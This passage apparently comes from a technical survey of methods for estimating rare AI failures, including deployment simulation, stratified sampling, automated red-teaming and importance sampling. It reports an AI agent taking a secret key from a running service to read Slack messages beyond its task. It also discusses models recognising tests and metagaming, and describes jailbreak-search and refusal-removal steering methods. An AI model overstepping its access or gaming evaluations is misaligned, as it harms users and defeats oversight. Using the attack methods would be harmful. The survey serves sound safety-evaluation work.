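The small prompt-distribution error is encouraging, but it was measured across releases a few months apart with broadly similar features. The prompts users send also change while a single model is in use. Failure rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, though updates to the system prompt, the product's standing instructions to the model, may explain some of that. Williams and colleagues sampled from long periods to get broad coverage, but now think using only the most recent weeks might have worked better.

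### Sessions with tools

Tools make a realistic environment much harder to build. An agent's session can include hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and a tester can't give an unreleased model access to live systems to find out whether it damages them. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' outputs. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used Codex, the company's coding agent.

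To test how realistic the simulated sessions were, the researchers showed a judge model a real and a simulated ending to the same session and asked it to pick the real one. At first, the judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the tool simulator access to the original session, a copy of the code from the date of that session, a database of past tool replies and read-only versions of network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

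OpenAI has since used the method to compare models. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it had Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol each continue the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, a difference too large to attribute to chance. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. OpenAI treats the comparison as a signal about risk inside the company, because outside users give the model different work.

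### Prompts that look like tests

Using real conversations also reduces a bias that a larger sample can't fix. Williams and colleagues asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 whether transcripts of the model's work each came from real use or from a test. They also checked GPT-5.2's written reasoning for metagaming (reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the work) and for statements that it was being tested for alignment.

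| Source of the prompts | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The detector classified between 98.9% and 100% of transcripts as tests across all the traditional tests. This alone doesn't show that GPT-5.2 behaves differently on them. The detector relied mostly on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions, and many of its false alarms in real traffic involved users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that current models' awareness of being tested has already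 influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

To see how much this can bias a sample, let s be the share of prompts that look like tests, r_T the failure rate on those prompts and r_R the rate on all others. The overall failure rate is

s × r_T + (1 − s) × r_R.

In real use, the share of prompts that look like tests, s, is about 0.05. In a traditional test it is close to 1, so the test provides almost no information about r_R, the failure rate on the other prompts. Suppose a model fails once in 100,000 prompts that look like tests and once in 1,000 of the rest. Its failure rate in real use is then about 95 times the rate a traditional test would measure. A test can also overestimate the failure rate, because, as OpenAI notes, a model may be careless when it believes that nothing in the test is real.

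Newer models may recognise an evaluation even when the prompts are realistic. In 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Because the original sessions came from a mixture of models, OpenAI gives more weight to the results from the judge that had to pick the real ending. That judge chose Astra's simulated ending 42.6% of the time. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model showed signs of awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This check can only exclude awareness that appears in a model's written output, and Anthropic's examination of Claude Mythos Preview suggests that it doesn't always appear there.

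### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers have no access to ChatGPT's traffic. The best-tested alternative is WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their chats published, so they may have held back some sensitive requests.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 answer messages from 100,000 WildChat conversations. Forecasts based on their answers were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, while forecasts based on recent ChatGPT traffic were off by a factor of 1.75. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

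Some errors are much larger than the average. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with two older models added. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with the actual rates, and 95% of them fell within a factor of about 11 of those rates. With WildChat prompts, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at about the rate seen in real use, even though the behaviour was new with that model. But in the six categories most closely tied to agents' work, errors were about 37 times as large as in the others.

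WildChat's age and simplicity probably explain much of this. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting. A judge can also use a model's private reasoning to tell a lie from a mistake, but outside researchers usually can't read it. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the judge, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1 times, although a difference of that size could be due to chance.

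Researchers can use a public dataset to compare different companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll ranked 15 models from four developers on 10,000 WildChat prompts. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents scenarios to bring out high-stakes misbehaviour, the two rankings were almost identical. One explanation is that ordinary failures are some evidence of dangerous ones. Another is that common failures also drive much of Petri's overall score, which Sheahan and Carroll consider the more cautious reading. If so, neither ranking is much evidence about rare, severe behaviour.

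### What the sample leaves out

Even a sample of real traffic represents only the traffic it comes from. For the ChatGPT forecasts, Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats, business accounts, Codex, conversations with attached files, and the API that other companies use to build products. Safety training may not cover some of the work agents do, and much of that work happens in the excluded traffic. People who want to hide a request also have a reason to use Temporary Chats.

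Old conversations also contain no requests that depend on new features. And because a prefix includes the old model's replies, the simulation cannot show where the new model's own earlier replies would have led.

The audit for unknown failures also has a detection threshold. After GPT-5.4's release, it found no new kind of misaligned behaviour in the 700,000 real conversations, so Williams and colleagues infer that none occurred at a rate of about one in 35,000 (0.00286%) or more. The calculation resembles the zero-failure bound, but it assumes that the audit detects a new kind of failure only if the failure appears at least ten times. At the threshold rate, a failure would appear 20 times on average and have a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The team allowed for up to ten new kinds of failure, so the chance of missing any of them is at most 5%.

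No one has measured whether the audit detects everything that appears ten times. The main evidence is that it would have caught calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, a fairly common failure. At ChatGPT's volume, a failure just below the threshold would occur about 70,000 times a day. For known failures, which a judge can count one by one, OpenAI estimates that the lowest rate it can expect to measure is about one in 200,000 messages.

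A simulation of a million conversations will usually miss rarer failures, such as one that occurs once in ten million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the skew, but this can't help with a failure that no past conversation would trigger.

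## Dividing the prompt space into categories and searching for failures

A random sample of real conversations contains few prompts of any unusual kind. If one conversation in 1,000 is in Swahili, a sample of 10,000 will contain about ten, too few to show much about how the model behaves in Swahili. To cover unusual prompts, a tester can reserve part of the sample for each kind or search for prompts that make the model fail.

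### Choosing the strata

Stratified sampling divides the population of prompts into categories, called strata, and samples each one separately. The tester needs rules that put every prompt in exactly one stratum. Useful criteria include the topic, the kind of user, the language, the length of the conversation so far and the tools the model can use. Tools deserve particular attention because safety training in conversation has often failed to carry over to tool use. A tester might separate sessions in which the model can only read files from those in which it can change files or spend money.

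Some of these features are easier to record than others. Software can count the turns in a conversation and list the available tools, but a developer often has to guess from the text whether a user is a chemist, a teenager or someone in distress. If a classifier makes that guess, its mistakes put prompts in the wrong strata.

The number of strata grows quickly when a tester combines features. Fourteen topics in eight languages make 112 strata. Adding three kinds of user, three conversation lengths and four sets of tools makes 4,032. Ruling out a 1% failure rate in each stratum with 95% confidence would take 299 prompts without a failure, or about 1.2 million across all strata. Most testers will therefore have to merge strata in which they expect the model to behave similarly, and a merged stratum can hide a failure that depends on one combination of features.

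### Allocating the sample

To turn the results from separate strata into one failure rate, the tester needs to know how common each stratum is in real use. Write W_h for the share of real prompts in stratum h, and p̂_h for the share of tested prompts in that stratum that fail. The stratified estimate is

p̂ = Σ W_h p̂_h.

Weighting each stratum's failure rate by its share of traffic corrects for oversampling, so a tester can take as many prompts as they like from a rare stratum without biasing the average. A developer can estimate these shares by sorting a sample of traffic into the strata. An unreleased feature has no traffic to sample, so its weight is a guess, and if the guess is ten times too low, so is the feature's estimated contribution to the overall failure rate. It is safer to report that stratum's failure rate separately.

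With n_h prompts from stratum h and one response to each, the variance of the estimate is

Σ W_h² S_h²/n_h, where S_h = √[p_h(1 − p_h)].

S_h is the standard deviation of the results within the stratum. It is largest, at 0.5, when half the responses fail, and close to zero when failures are very rare. For a fixed total number of prompts, the variance is smallest when n_h is proportional to W_h S_h. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) applies it to the evaluation of AI models. The paper also gives a version for unequal costs, in which n_h is proportional to W_h S_h/√c_h and c_h is the cost of one result. If an expert has to write the prompts for one stratum and each result costs 100 times as much as usual, that stratum should get a tenth as many prompts as it otherwise would.

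The rule can assign a large part of the sample to a very small stratum. Suppose a company is adding a payment tool to its chatbot and expects people to use it in 0.1% of conversations.

| | Ordinary chat | Payment tool |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real use, W | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Failure rate | 9 in 100 million | 10% |
| Standard deviation, S | 0.0003 | 0.3 |
| W × S | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| Prompts, out of 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

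The overall failure rate is about one in 10,000, and almost all of it comes from the payment tool. The stratified test estimates that rate with a standard error of about 6% of the rate. A simple random sample of 10,000 prompts would include about ten that involve payments, and its standard error would be as large as the rate. Matching the stratified test's precision would take about 2.8 million randomly chosen prompts.

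But this allocation depends on the failure rates that the tester is trying to measure. If ordinary chat failed once in 10,000 prompts instead of nine times in 100 million, the payment tool should get only about 290 of the 10,000 prompts. The test could not reliably reveal that mistake. Even if all 5,000 prompts from ordinary chat produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.06%, six times the overall rate in the example. The developer can therefore trust the small standard error only if they have other evidence that ordinary chat is extremely safe, such as a very large sample from the previous model's traffic.

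Testers usually estimate the standard deviations with a pilot study, but this works poorly for rare failures. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) describes a pilot of ten outputs per stratum. It adds half a failure and half a success to each stratum's results before calculating the failure rate, so that ten clean outputs don't give an estimated standard deviation of zero. In the payment example, ten clean outputs from ordinary chat would give an estimate of 0.21, about 700 times the true value. If the pilot found one failure among ten payment prompts, the rule would then assign about 16 of the remaining 9,980 prompts to the payment tool. The correction keeps the tester from neglecting a stratum just because its pilot found no failures, but ten outputs can't distinguish a failure rate of nine in 100 million from one of several percent.

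Morikawa and colleagues reduce this problem by updating the allocation after every result. Their method keeps a range of plausible standard deviations for each stratum and draws one at random from each range. It then samples from the stratum where, given those values, another result would reduce the variance most. A stratum with few results has a wide range, so the method still samples from it sometimes. In a test on online comments, the method's squared error was 7% to 14% lower than with equal allocation, while simpler methods that relied on a small pilot sometimes did more than ten times worse than the ideal. But the errors counted in that test were far more common than one in a million, and results that are all clean give any allocation method little information about a stratum.

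A smaller model's answers can also guide how prompts are grouped and sampled. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a small model answer each test question ten times and grouped the questions by how much its answers disagreed. They used that disagreement to decide how many of a larger model's answers to grade in each group, which cut the squared error by up to 28% compared with random sampling. They tested academic knowledge and visual reasoning, where wrong answers are common. A small model can help with safety testing only if it tends to fail on the same kinds of prompt as the large one.

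Neyman allocation also assumes that all failures matter equally. A tester can instead weight each failure by its harm and estimate the average harm. If a failure with the payment tool does 100 times as much harm as one in ordinary chat, the weighting multiplies the payment tool's standard deviation by 100, and the payment tool gets 99% of the sample. To set a limit on the failure rate in every stratum, and not only on the average, a tester needs a minimum sample from each one, however little traffic it has. For a 1% limit, for example, each stratum needs 299 prompts with no failures.

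### How instructions shape what red-teamers find

Some categories of prompt rarely appear in real traffic, so someone has to write them, and the instructions they receive affect what they find. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. The instructions ranged from a request to make the AI behave badly to prompts of more than 500 words.

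The researchers then measured the effect in an experiment with simulated red-teamers. They took instructions from five real exercises and wrote nine versions of each, 45 in total. Each version named one of three risk domains (physical harm, psychological harm or harm to people's autonomy) at one of three levels of detail. A language model followed each version to write 100 attack prompts. The researchers tried these prompts on five open models, and another model judged the responses.

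The risk domain mattered almost as much as the model under test. A typical change of domain multiplied the odds of a successful attack by 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change of model. Those changes would raise a success rate of 17% to about 20% and 21%. Both effects are modest, and they come from only three domains and five models. Three of the models were made by Mistral, and a more varied set might have differed much more.

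More detailed instructions sometimes made the attacks less successful. Attacks on GLM-5.2, the largest of the five models, succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions mentioned only physical harm in general, but 5.3% of the time when they specified one severe physical harm, probably because the model's defences are strongest against well-known dangers. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included worked examples (21.7% against 14.4%), but only certain exercises included examples, so other differences between the exercises may explain some of the gap.

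Feffer and colleagues present the simulations as a reason to study human red-teamers, who may respond differently. In a stratified test, the practical risk is mistaking the effect of different instructions for a difference between strata. If one team gets worked examples for fraud and another gets only a definition of self-harm, a lower success rate for self-harm doesn't show that the model is safer there.

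### Searching for categories of ordinary prompts

A tester can stratify only by features that someone has thought of, but automated search can find others. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues used one language model to write test prompts for another, and in some versions trained the first model to provoke more failures. This approach tends to settle on a few successful tricks. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) countered that tendency with a grid of ten risk categories by ten styles of attack. The program repeatedly took a prompt from one cell, rewrote it to suit another, and replaced the prompt already there if the new one drew a more unsafe response. After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the 100 prompts in the grid succeeded against two Llama models.

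Such searches mostly produce prompts that ordinary users would never type. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, search instead for categories of ordinary messages that often lead to bad responses. A category is a short description, such as messages in Chinese that ask about family roles. Each category covers many possible wordings, so a failure that is common within one is likely to reach real users.

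The method needs three trained models. Rahn and colleagues collected 1.4 million messages, mostly from public datasets of chats, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet list ten features of each, such as tone, topic and format. They used this data to train one model to propose realistic categories and another to write realistic messages that fit a given category. The third, a reward model, scores how badly a response breaks a given principle, such as that an assistant should not encourage illegal behaviour. A category's score is the average over 16 messages.

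One of the two search methods tried was category-level reinforcement learning. The model that proposes categories gets a reward when the target responds badly, so it gradually proposes more categories that elicit bad responses. The model that writes the messages doesn't change, which keeps the messages from turning into contrived attacks.

The alternative, query-category iteration, trains nothing further:

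1. The program samples messages from random categories, sends them to the target and keeps the five that led to the worst responses.
2. A strong language model describes what the five messages have in common, and the description becomes a new category.
3. The program tries messages from that category, from looser versions with some features removed, and from new random categories.
4. It again keeps the five worst cases and returns to the second step.

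Fifteen of these searches run in parallel, because each tends to settle quickly on whatever it found at the start.

With a budget of 102,400 messages per search, reinforcement learning and the iterative method both found categories where the models behaved worse than in those found by random sampling, in every comparison. For the principle that an assistant should not advocate AI supremacy, the best category for Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.9 with random sampling, 11.7 with reinforcement learning and 10.9 with the iterative method. The iterative method usually did better on small budgets. The scores show that the searches worked, but they have no natural unit, so they don't measure how many more failures the searches found.

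To find failures that would surprise a developer, Rahn and colleagues also excluded messages that openly asked for bad behaviour. When asked for brief lists of business ideas in the grey market for cars, which is unofficial but legal, Claude Opus 4.1 often suggested crimes such as insurance fraud. GPT-4.1-Mini included improvised weapons in lists of items useful for surviving prison. These models are old, but developers could run the same search on new ones.

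Some categories depended on a combination of features. Rahn and colleagues reported that Llama was far more likely to predict that AI would rule humanity when a question about future technology was in Chinese and asked for a sequential list. A tester who divided prompts only by language would have grouped these questions with all other Chinese prompts and might have seen nothing unusual.

Once a search has found a category, the tester can treat it as a stratum, estimate its share of traffic and measure its failure rate. If one message in 100,000 belongs to the category and half of those messages lead to a failure, a service that receives 2.5 billion messages a day would have about 12,500 failures a day from that category.

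The tester needs fresh messages for that measurement, because the worst result in a search is probably due partly to chance. Suppose a search tries 6,400 categories with 16 messages each, which would use the whole budget of 102,400, and every category has a true failure rate of 10%. There is a 96% chance that the model will fail on seven or more of the 16 messages in at least one category. Such a category would appear to have a failure rate of 44% or higher, although its true rate is 10%, the same as the others.

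### Steering the responses

If the bad response is rare, even a well-chosen prompt will usually fail to produce it. A tester who can read the model's next-token probabilities can steer the responses too. For each token, the software calculates the probabilities twice, once for the conversation as it stands and once with an added instruction to show the behaviour. It discards any token that the model would almost never choose without the instruction, then samples from a blend of the two sets of probabilities. The model that plays the user can also revise its approach between conversations, based on which earlier ones came closest to a failure.

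This method can quickly produce a response that the model might have given unprompted, which developers can study, use in training or use to test a monitor. It does not show how likely the response was, because each token may be fairly plausible while the whole sequence is extremely improbable. A hundred slightly unusual choices in a row seldom happen by chance. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities, which outside testers of commercial systems often lack, and it works poorly if the model refuses even with the added instruction.

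### Measuring the breadth of a search

A search for failures may find the same one many times, so *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes three measures of a search besides its success rate. The researchers, most of them at Meta, built an automated attacker that works from written descriptions of prohibited content instead of a list of example requests.

- Coverage is the share of combinations of policy and language in which more than 1,000 of 10,000 attempts succeed, not counting prompts that closely resemble earlier successes.
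- Diversity is the average number of distinct topics among 1,000 successful prompts, which a program counts by grouping prompts with similar meanings.
- Fidelity measures how closely the prompts resemble real users' messages, judged by how predictable they are to a small language model trained on such messages.

Improving one measure often worsens another. Hu and colleagues tested several versions of their attacker in English against Llama-3.1-8B, using 14 policies.

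| Attacker | Coverage | Diversity | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.3% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Trained on its own successes | 92.9% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Trained after removing similar successes | 85.9% | 346 | 0.436 |
| Also trained to prefer realistic prompts | 85.9% | 321 | 0.506 |

Training the attacker on everything that had worked made it succeed under more policies, but with fewer topics and less realistic prompts. Removing similar examples from the training data nearly doubled the number of topics, but the attacker then succeeded under fewer policies. This last version still did better than the untrained attacker on all three measures.

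Hu and colleagues' coverage score rises when the search improves, but also when the model under test becomes less safe, so it is not the same as test coverage. A low score could mean a safe model or a weak search. The score also ignores rare failures by design, because a prompt counted as successful in these tests only if all five sampled responses were unsafe. A prompt that elicits an unsafe response 50% of the time would meet that standard only about 3% of the time, and one that does so 1% of the time would almost never meet it.

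Diversity has a similar limit, because the program counts topics only among the failures the search has found. An attacker could cover 300 topics using only single-message conversations in which the model has no tools. The count also depends on how similar two prompts must be to share a topic, so scores from programs with different settings aren't comparable.

Even so, the measures can help a developer judge whether an attacker is still useful after a round of safety training. When Hu and colleagues trained a model twice to refuse the attacks they had found, the success rate of an unchanged attacker fell by about a third, from 21.1% to 13.7%. The success rate of an attacker they retrained after each round fell by about a fifth, from 48.4% to 39.4%, and the diversity of its attacks hardly changed. A developer who kept using the unchanged attacker would overestimate how much the model's safety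 had improved.

### What a search cannot estimate

A successful search proves that a failure exists but doesn't measure how often users will encounter it. The 92% in Rainbow Teaming, for example, is the success rate among prompts that survived 2,000 rounds of selection for effectiveness. Even Rahn and colleagues' method, which starts from realistic categories, departs from the natural frequencies by design in its later stages.

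A search can also miss whole regions of the prompt space that its generator never samples. Rahn and colleagues trained their generators only on the first message of each conversation, so the search won't find failures that appear only after 30 turns or while the model is editing files. The grid in Rainbow Teaming contains only the risks and styles its designers listed. Generating more prompts doesn't fix either problem, because they come from the same generator.

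The search will also abandon prompts that cause an unfamiliar kind of harm if the scoring model gives that harm a low score. For these reasons, a search that finds nothing is good evidence of safety only if the same procedure has found the failure in models known to have it, as Kaur argues for red-teaming in general.

### When to stop

Most searches find new kinds of failure quickly at first and then more slowly. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, can help a tester decide whether to continue. The tester sorts the failures into types and counts the types that have appeared exactly once. If f₁ is that count and n is the number of attempts, the chance that the next attempt will show a new type is about

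f₁/n.

If 12 types of failure have each appeared exactly once in 2,000 attempts, the estimated chance that the next attempt finds a new type is 12/2,000, or 0.6%. The tester can expect to need about 170 more attempts to find one. Types that have appeared more than once don't enter the formula.

The number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of attempts n, estimates the chance that the next attempt reveals a new type. If a type turns up with probability q in each attempt, the chance of seeing it exactly once in n attempts is nq(1 − q)^(n−1). Dividing by n gives q(1 − q)^(n−1), which is the chance that the type first appears in the last attempt. Adding this up over all types gives the chance that the last attempt reveals a new type. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier, 2018) shows that the estimate is too high on average, but by no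 more than 1/n, which is 0.05 percentage points for 2,000 attempts.

A single estimate can be much further off. Chance variation in the count of 12 makes any value from about 0.3% to 1% plausible. Bubeck and colleagues also prove an error limit that holds for any distribution of types, but with 2,000 attempts and 95% confidence it is at least six percentage points, ten times the estimate. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026), which uses the estimate to decide when to stop rerunning a method for grouping data, warns that a rule based on it alone may stop too early when the sample is small. A tester who checks after every attempt and stops the first time the estimate falls below a target is especially likely to stop because the estimate is low by chance.

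The formula is also misleading when the tester has found no failures. The count f₁ is then zero, so the estimate is zero too, even after only ten attempts. The zero-failure bound is a better guide. After 2,000 independent attempts without a failure, the bound on the chance of a failure on the next attempt is about 0.15%.

Software testers have used the estimate for years. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares testing a program to surveying the insects in a rainforest, because the rare species an ecologist has already found give some indication of how many remain to be found. Its estimates concern fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs. Experience with fuzzing shows how the estimate can go wrong when testers apply it to language models.

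The most serious problem is that the estimate assumes every attempt is an independent draw from the same distribution, while a search that builds on its successes gets better at finding failures. In experiments on six programs, Böhme found that the estimates still became more accurate as testing continued. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz later concluded in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) that standard estimators substantially understate the remaining risk in such searches. An engineer who relied on them might need to test for orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk.

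Both of Rahn and colleagues' methods adapt in this way. A tester could avoid the problem by freezing the search so that it stops learning, drawing a separate batch of prompts from it, and counting the types that appear once in that batch and had not appeared before it. The result would apply to the frozen search. If the search resumed learning, its chance of finding something new could rise again.

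The tester must also fix the classification of failures in advance. If 12 types have appeared once each and the tester merges them into three broader types with four failures each, the count of types seen once falls to zero, and so does the estimate. Splitting types more finely would raise the estimate, though neither change affects the model.

One long conversation may reveal several new types, which makes the formula overestimate the chance of finding something new. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) corrects for this by counting the attempts that contain at least one type seen only once, instead of the types themselves. If five of the 12 types came from one conversation and the other seven from separate ones, the count would be eight and the estimate 0.4%. In the paper's tests on eight programs, the corrected estimate's median error was a fifth of the original's.

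Even an accurate estimate doesn't measure how many types remain or how serious they are. A 0.6% chance could come from 60 undiscovered types that each appear once in 10,000 attempts or from 6,000 that each appear once in a million, and one of them might be more serious than everything the search has found so far.

When the estimate for one generator becomes low, switching to another may be more useful than stopping. Bubeck and colleagues give a rule for dividing attempts among several generators. It adds a bonus to each generator's Good-Turing estimate, larger for generators with fewer attempts, and uses the generator with the highest total. They prove that this finds items about as fast as the best possible strategy when the number of items is very large, assuming the generators don't overlap and each draws its items with equal probability. Red-teaming generators meet neither assumption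 exactly, though the rule also did well in simulations that relaxed them. But if none of the generators writes prompts for sessions with tools, every estimate can fall to zero while the failures that depend on tools remain undiscovered.

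## Estimating rare failures by oversampling and reweighting

A search for failures finds them more often than they normally occur, so its success rate doesn't show how common they are. Importance sampling can estimate their normal frequency. The tester samples from an altered distribution, called the proposal distribution, in which failures are more frequent, then divides each failure's count by how many times more likely the alteration made it. Engineers and financial analysts have long used this technique for events that are too rare to study by waiting for them to happen.

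### How reweighting works

Take a single prompt x. Write P(o|x) for the probability that the model under test gives response o, and Q(o|x) for the probability under the proposal. The elicitation probability p(x) is the sum of P(o|x) over all the responses that fail. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(o|x) leaves the sum unchanged:

p(x) = Σ P(o|x) B(o) = Σ Q(o|x) × [P(o|x)/Q(o|x)] × B(o).

The last expression is an average over responses drawn from the proposal. The tester can therefore draw n responses from Q, give each one the weight w = P(o|x)/Q(o|x), and estimate

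p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(oᵢ) B(oᵢ).

If a harmful response is 2,000 times as likely under the proposal distribution Q as under the real model, each appearance of that response counts as 1/2,000 of a failure. The estimate is right on average as long as Q can produce every failing response that the real model could.

Suppose the true failure rate is one in 10,000 and the tester wants a standard error of 10% of that rate. With direct sampling, the relative standard error is about 1/√(np), where n is the number of responses and p is the true rate, so the tester needs about 100 failures, which takes about a million responses. Now suppose a proposal fails 20% of the time and all its failures have the same weight, which must be 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. A sample of 400 responses will contain about 80 failures, which gives an estimate of about 80 × 0.0005/400 = 0.0001. If r is the proposal's failure rate, the squared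 relative standard error is (1 − r)/(rn), or 0.8/(0.2 × 400) = 0.01. The relative standard error is therefore the same 10%, with 400 responses instead of a million.

Real weights are never equal. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance into one part that comes from seeing too few failures and another that comes from uneven weights. In relative terms, it is

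(1 − r + χ²)/(rn),

where χ² is the variance of the failures' weights divided by the square of their mean. In the same example, uneven weights quickly use up the saving.

| Standard deviation of the weights, as a multiple of their mean | Responses needed for a 10% error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 400 |
| 1 | 900 |
| 3 | 4,900 |
| 10 | 50,400 |
| 45 | about 1 million |

Weights can easily vary widely with language models, because the weight of a response is the product of the probability ratios for all its tokens. If the two models' probabilities differ by 2% on each of 200 tokens, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of 52. Altering the model more strongly produces more failures but also makes the weights more uneven, and most of the work in designing a proposal is balancing these two effects.

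This kind of reweighting sharpens the estimate for one prompt only, so a tester who wants an average failure rate still needs many prompts.

### Proposals made from a less safe model

Angell and colleagues build their proposal distribution from the model under test using activation steering, which alters a model's internal activity as it writes. They average the model's activity over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones, then take the difference between the averages as a direction associated with refusing. Removing some of the activity along that direction makes the model refuse less often.

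Blending the two models' next-token probabilities keeps the steered model close to the original. So does having the steered model write only the opening of the response and the original write the rest. After this handover both models assign the same probabilities, which cancel, so only the opening affects the weight. To choose the steering strength, the blend and the handover point, Angell and colleagues try random settings on a tenth of the requests and keep the combination that, after reweighting, gives the most probability to the failures they find.

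Angell and colleagues tested the method on the 313 harmful requests and five open models from their repeated-sampling experiment. For each request, they compared estimates from 1,000 responses drawn from the proposal distribution with estimates from 10,000 drawn directly from the model, and most agreed. The method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and they report that 500 are enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. In a second test, on leading questions that tempt a model to flatter the user or make things up, the method helped more with flattery, which was the rarer fault.

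The evidence is good for failure rates around one in 1,000 but weak at one in 10,000. A single failure in 10,000 direct samples is compatible with any true rate from about 0.00025% to 0.056%, so it can't confirm a precise estimate. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which direct sampling found no failures. A request with a true rate of one in 100,000 would enter the comparison only if direct sampling happened to find a failure, and the direct estimate would then be at least ten times too high.

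Steering also needs examples of the behaviour, and the calibration needs some failures, but both are hard to get for the rarest failures. Yang and colleagues avoid this by training the proposal with a method called iterative unalignment. It makes small changes to a copy of the model's weights to raise a surrogate, a smooth score that tends to rise as the failure becomes more likely. For an agent that gains elevated permissions and then deletes important data, the surrogate could be the probability of issuing a delete command. The surrogate need not match the failure exactly. If raising it also produces harmless deletions, the tester wastes some samples, but if it misses one route to the failure, the estimate may be badly wrong.

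Training also penalises the copy for drifting from the original, as measured by the KL divergence between their next-token probabilities at every step. The penalty increases automatically when the weights in the latest batch become too uneven. When training ends, the tester freezes the copy and draws fresh responses from it for the estimate.

Yang and colleagues tested this on 319 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion, using GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a version of Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion. Most of the events were a given word appearing in a text of 10 to 50 tokens. Such events are harmless, but they are well suited to testing an estimator because adding up the model's probability of writing the word at each step, until it appears, gives an accurate reference value without waiting for the word to occur.

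The trained proposal needed about 1,100 samples for its estimate to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability 95% of the time, for words with a probability between one in 100 million and one in 10 million in 50-token texts. Direct sampling would need about 92 million samples. Training took another 38,400 texts per event, and counting these, the reduction in sampling was about 950-fold.

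The saving shrinks or vanishes for other events. For three common words appearing in a given order, which happened in 0.26% of texts, training and sampling together took about 60 times as much computation as direct sampling. For three words appearing in any order, which had a probability of about four in a million, the saving was 11-fold, probably because the proposal had to cover every ordering. These tests also used nearly ideal surrogates, such as the probability of the target word itself, and nobody has an equally good surrogate for an agent concealing a mistake.

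### Giving more attention to promising openings

A tester can also leave the model unaltered and change how much effort goes into each partly written response. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapt a method that physicists use to simulate molecules:

1. The model starts many responses, each with an equal share of a total weight of 1.
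2. At a checkpoint, the program sorts the unfinished responses into groups that seem similarly likely to end in failure.
3. It gives each group about the same number of places. Copies fill the spare places in small groups, while large groups lose some members. Each group's total weight stays the same.
4. The model continues all the responses to the next checkpoint, and the process repeats until they are complete.
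5. The estimate is the total weight of the responses that fail.

Suppose 100 openings each have a weight of 0.01, and 98 look harmless while two look promising. The program then gives each group 50 places, so each harmless opening has a weight of 0.98/50 = 0.0196 and each promising one has a weight of 0.02/50 = 0.0004. If five of the promising ones end in failure and no others do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002.

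The estimate is right on average however the program forms the groups, but the choice of groups affects its precision. Liu and colleagues group early openings by the model's internal activity and later ones by a classifier's score for the text so far. They tested the method on a very small story-writing model and a prompt that led to a toxic story about once in 80,000 responses. With 14,336 responses per run, the best version was as precise as direct sampling with about twice as many responses. Grouping by the score alone was less precise than direct sampling, apparently because a short opening rarely shows whether the story will turn toxic.

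A twofold saving is modest, but the same experiment also retested Angell and colleagues' method, which did worse than direct sampling. Across 40 runs with the same total number of samples, its estimates varied more than direct sampling's would have. The published spread implies that the method would need about 1.6 times as many responses as direct sampling for the same precision. A test on one prompt and a tiny model can't overturn the earlier result, and Liu and colleagues were testing a competitor's method. But the 10- to 20-fold saving evidently doesn't carry over to every model and task.

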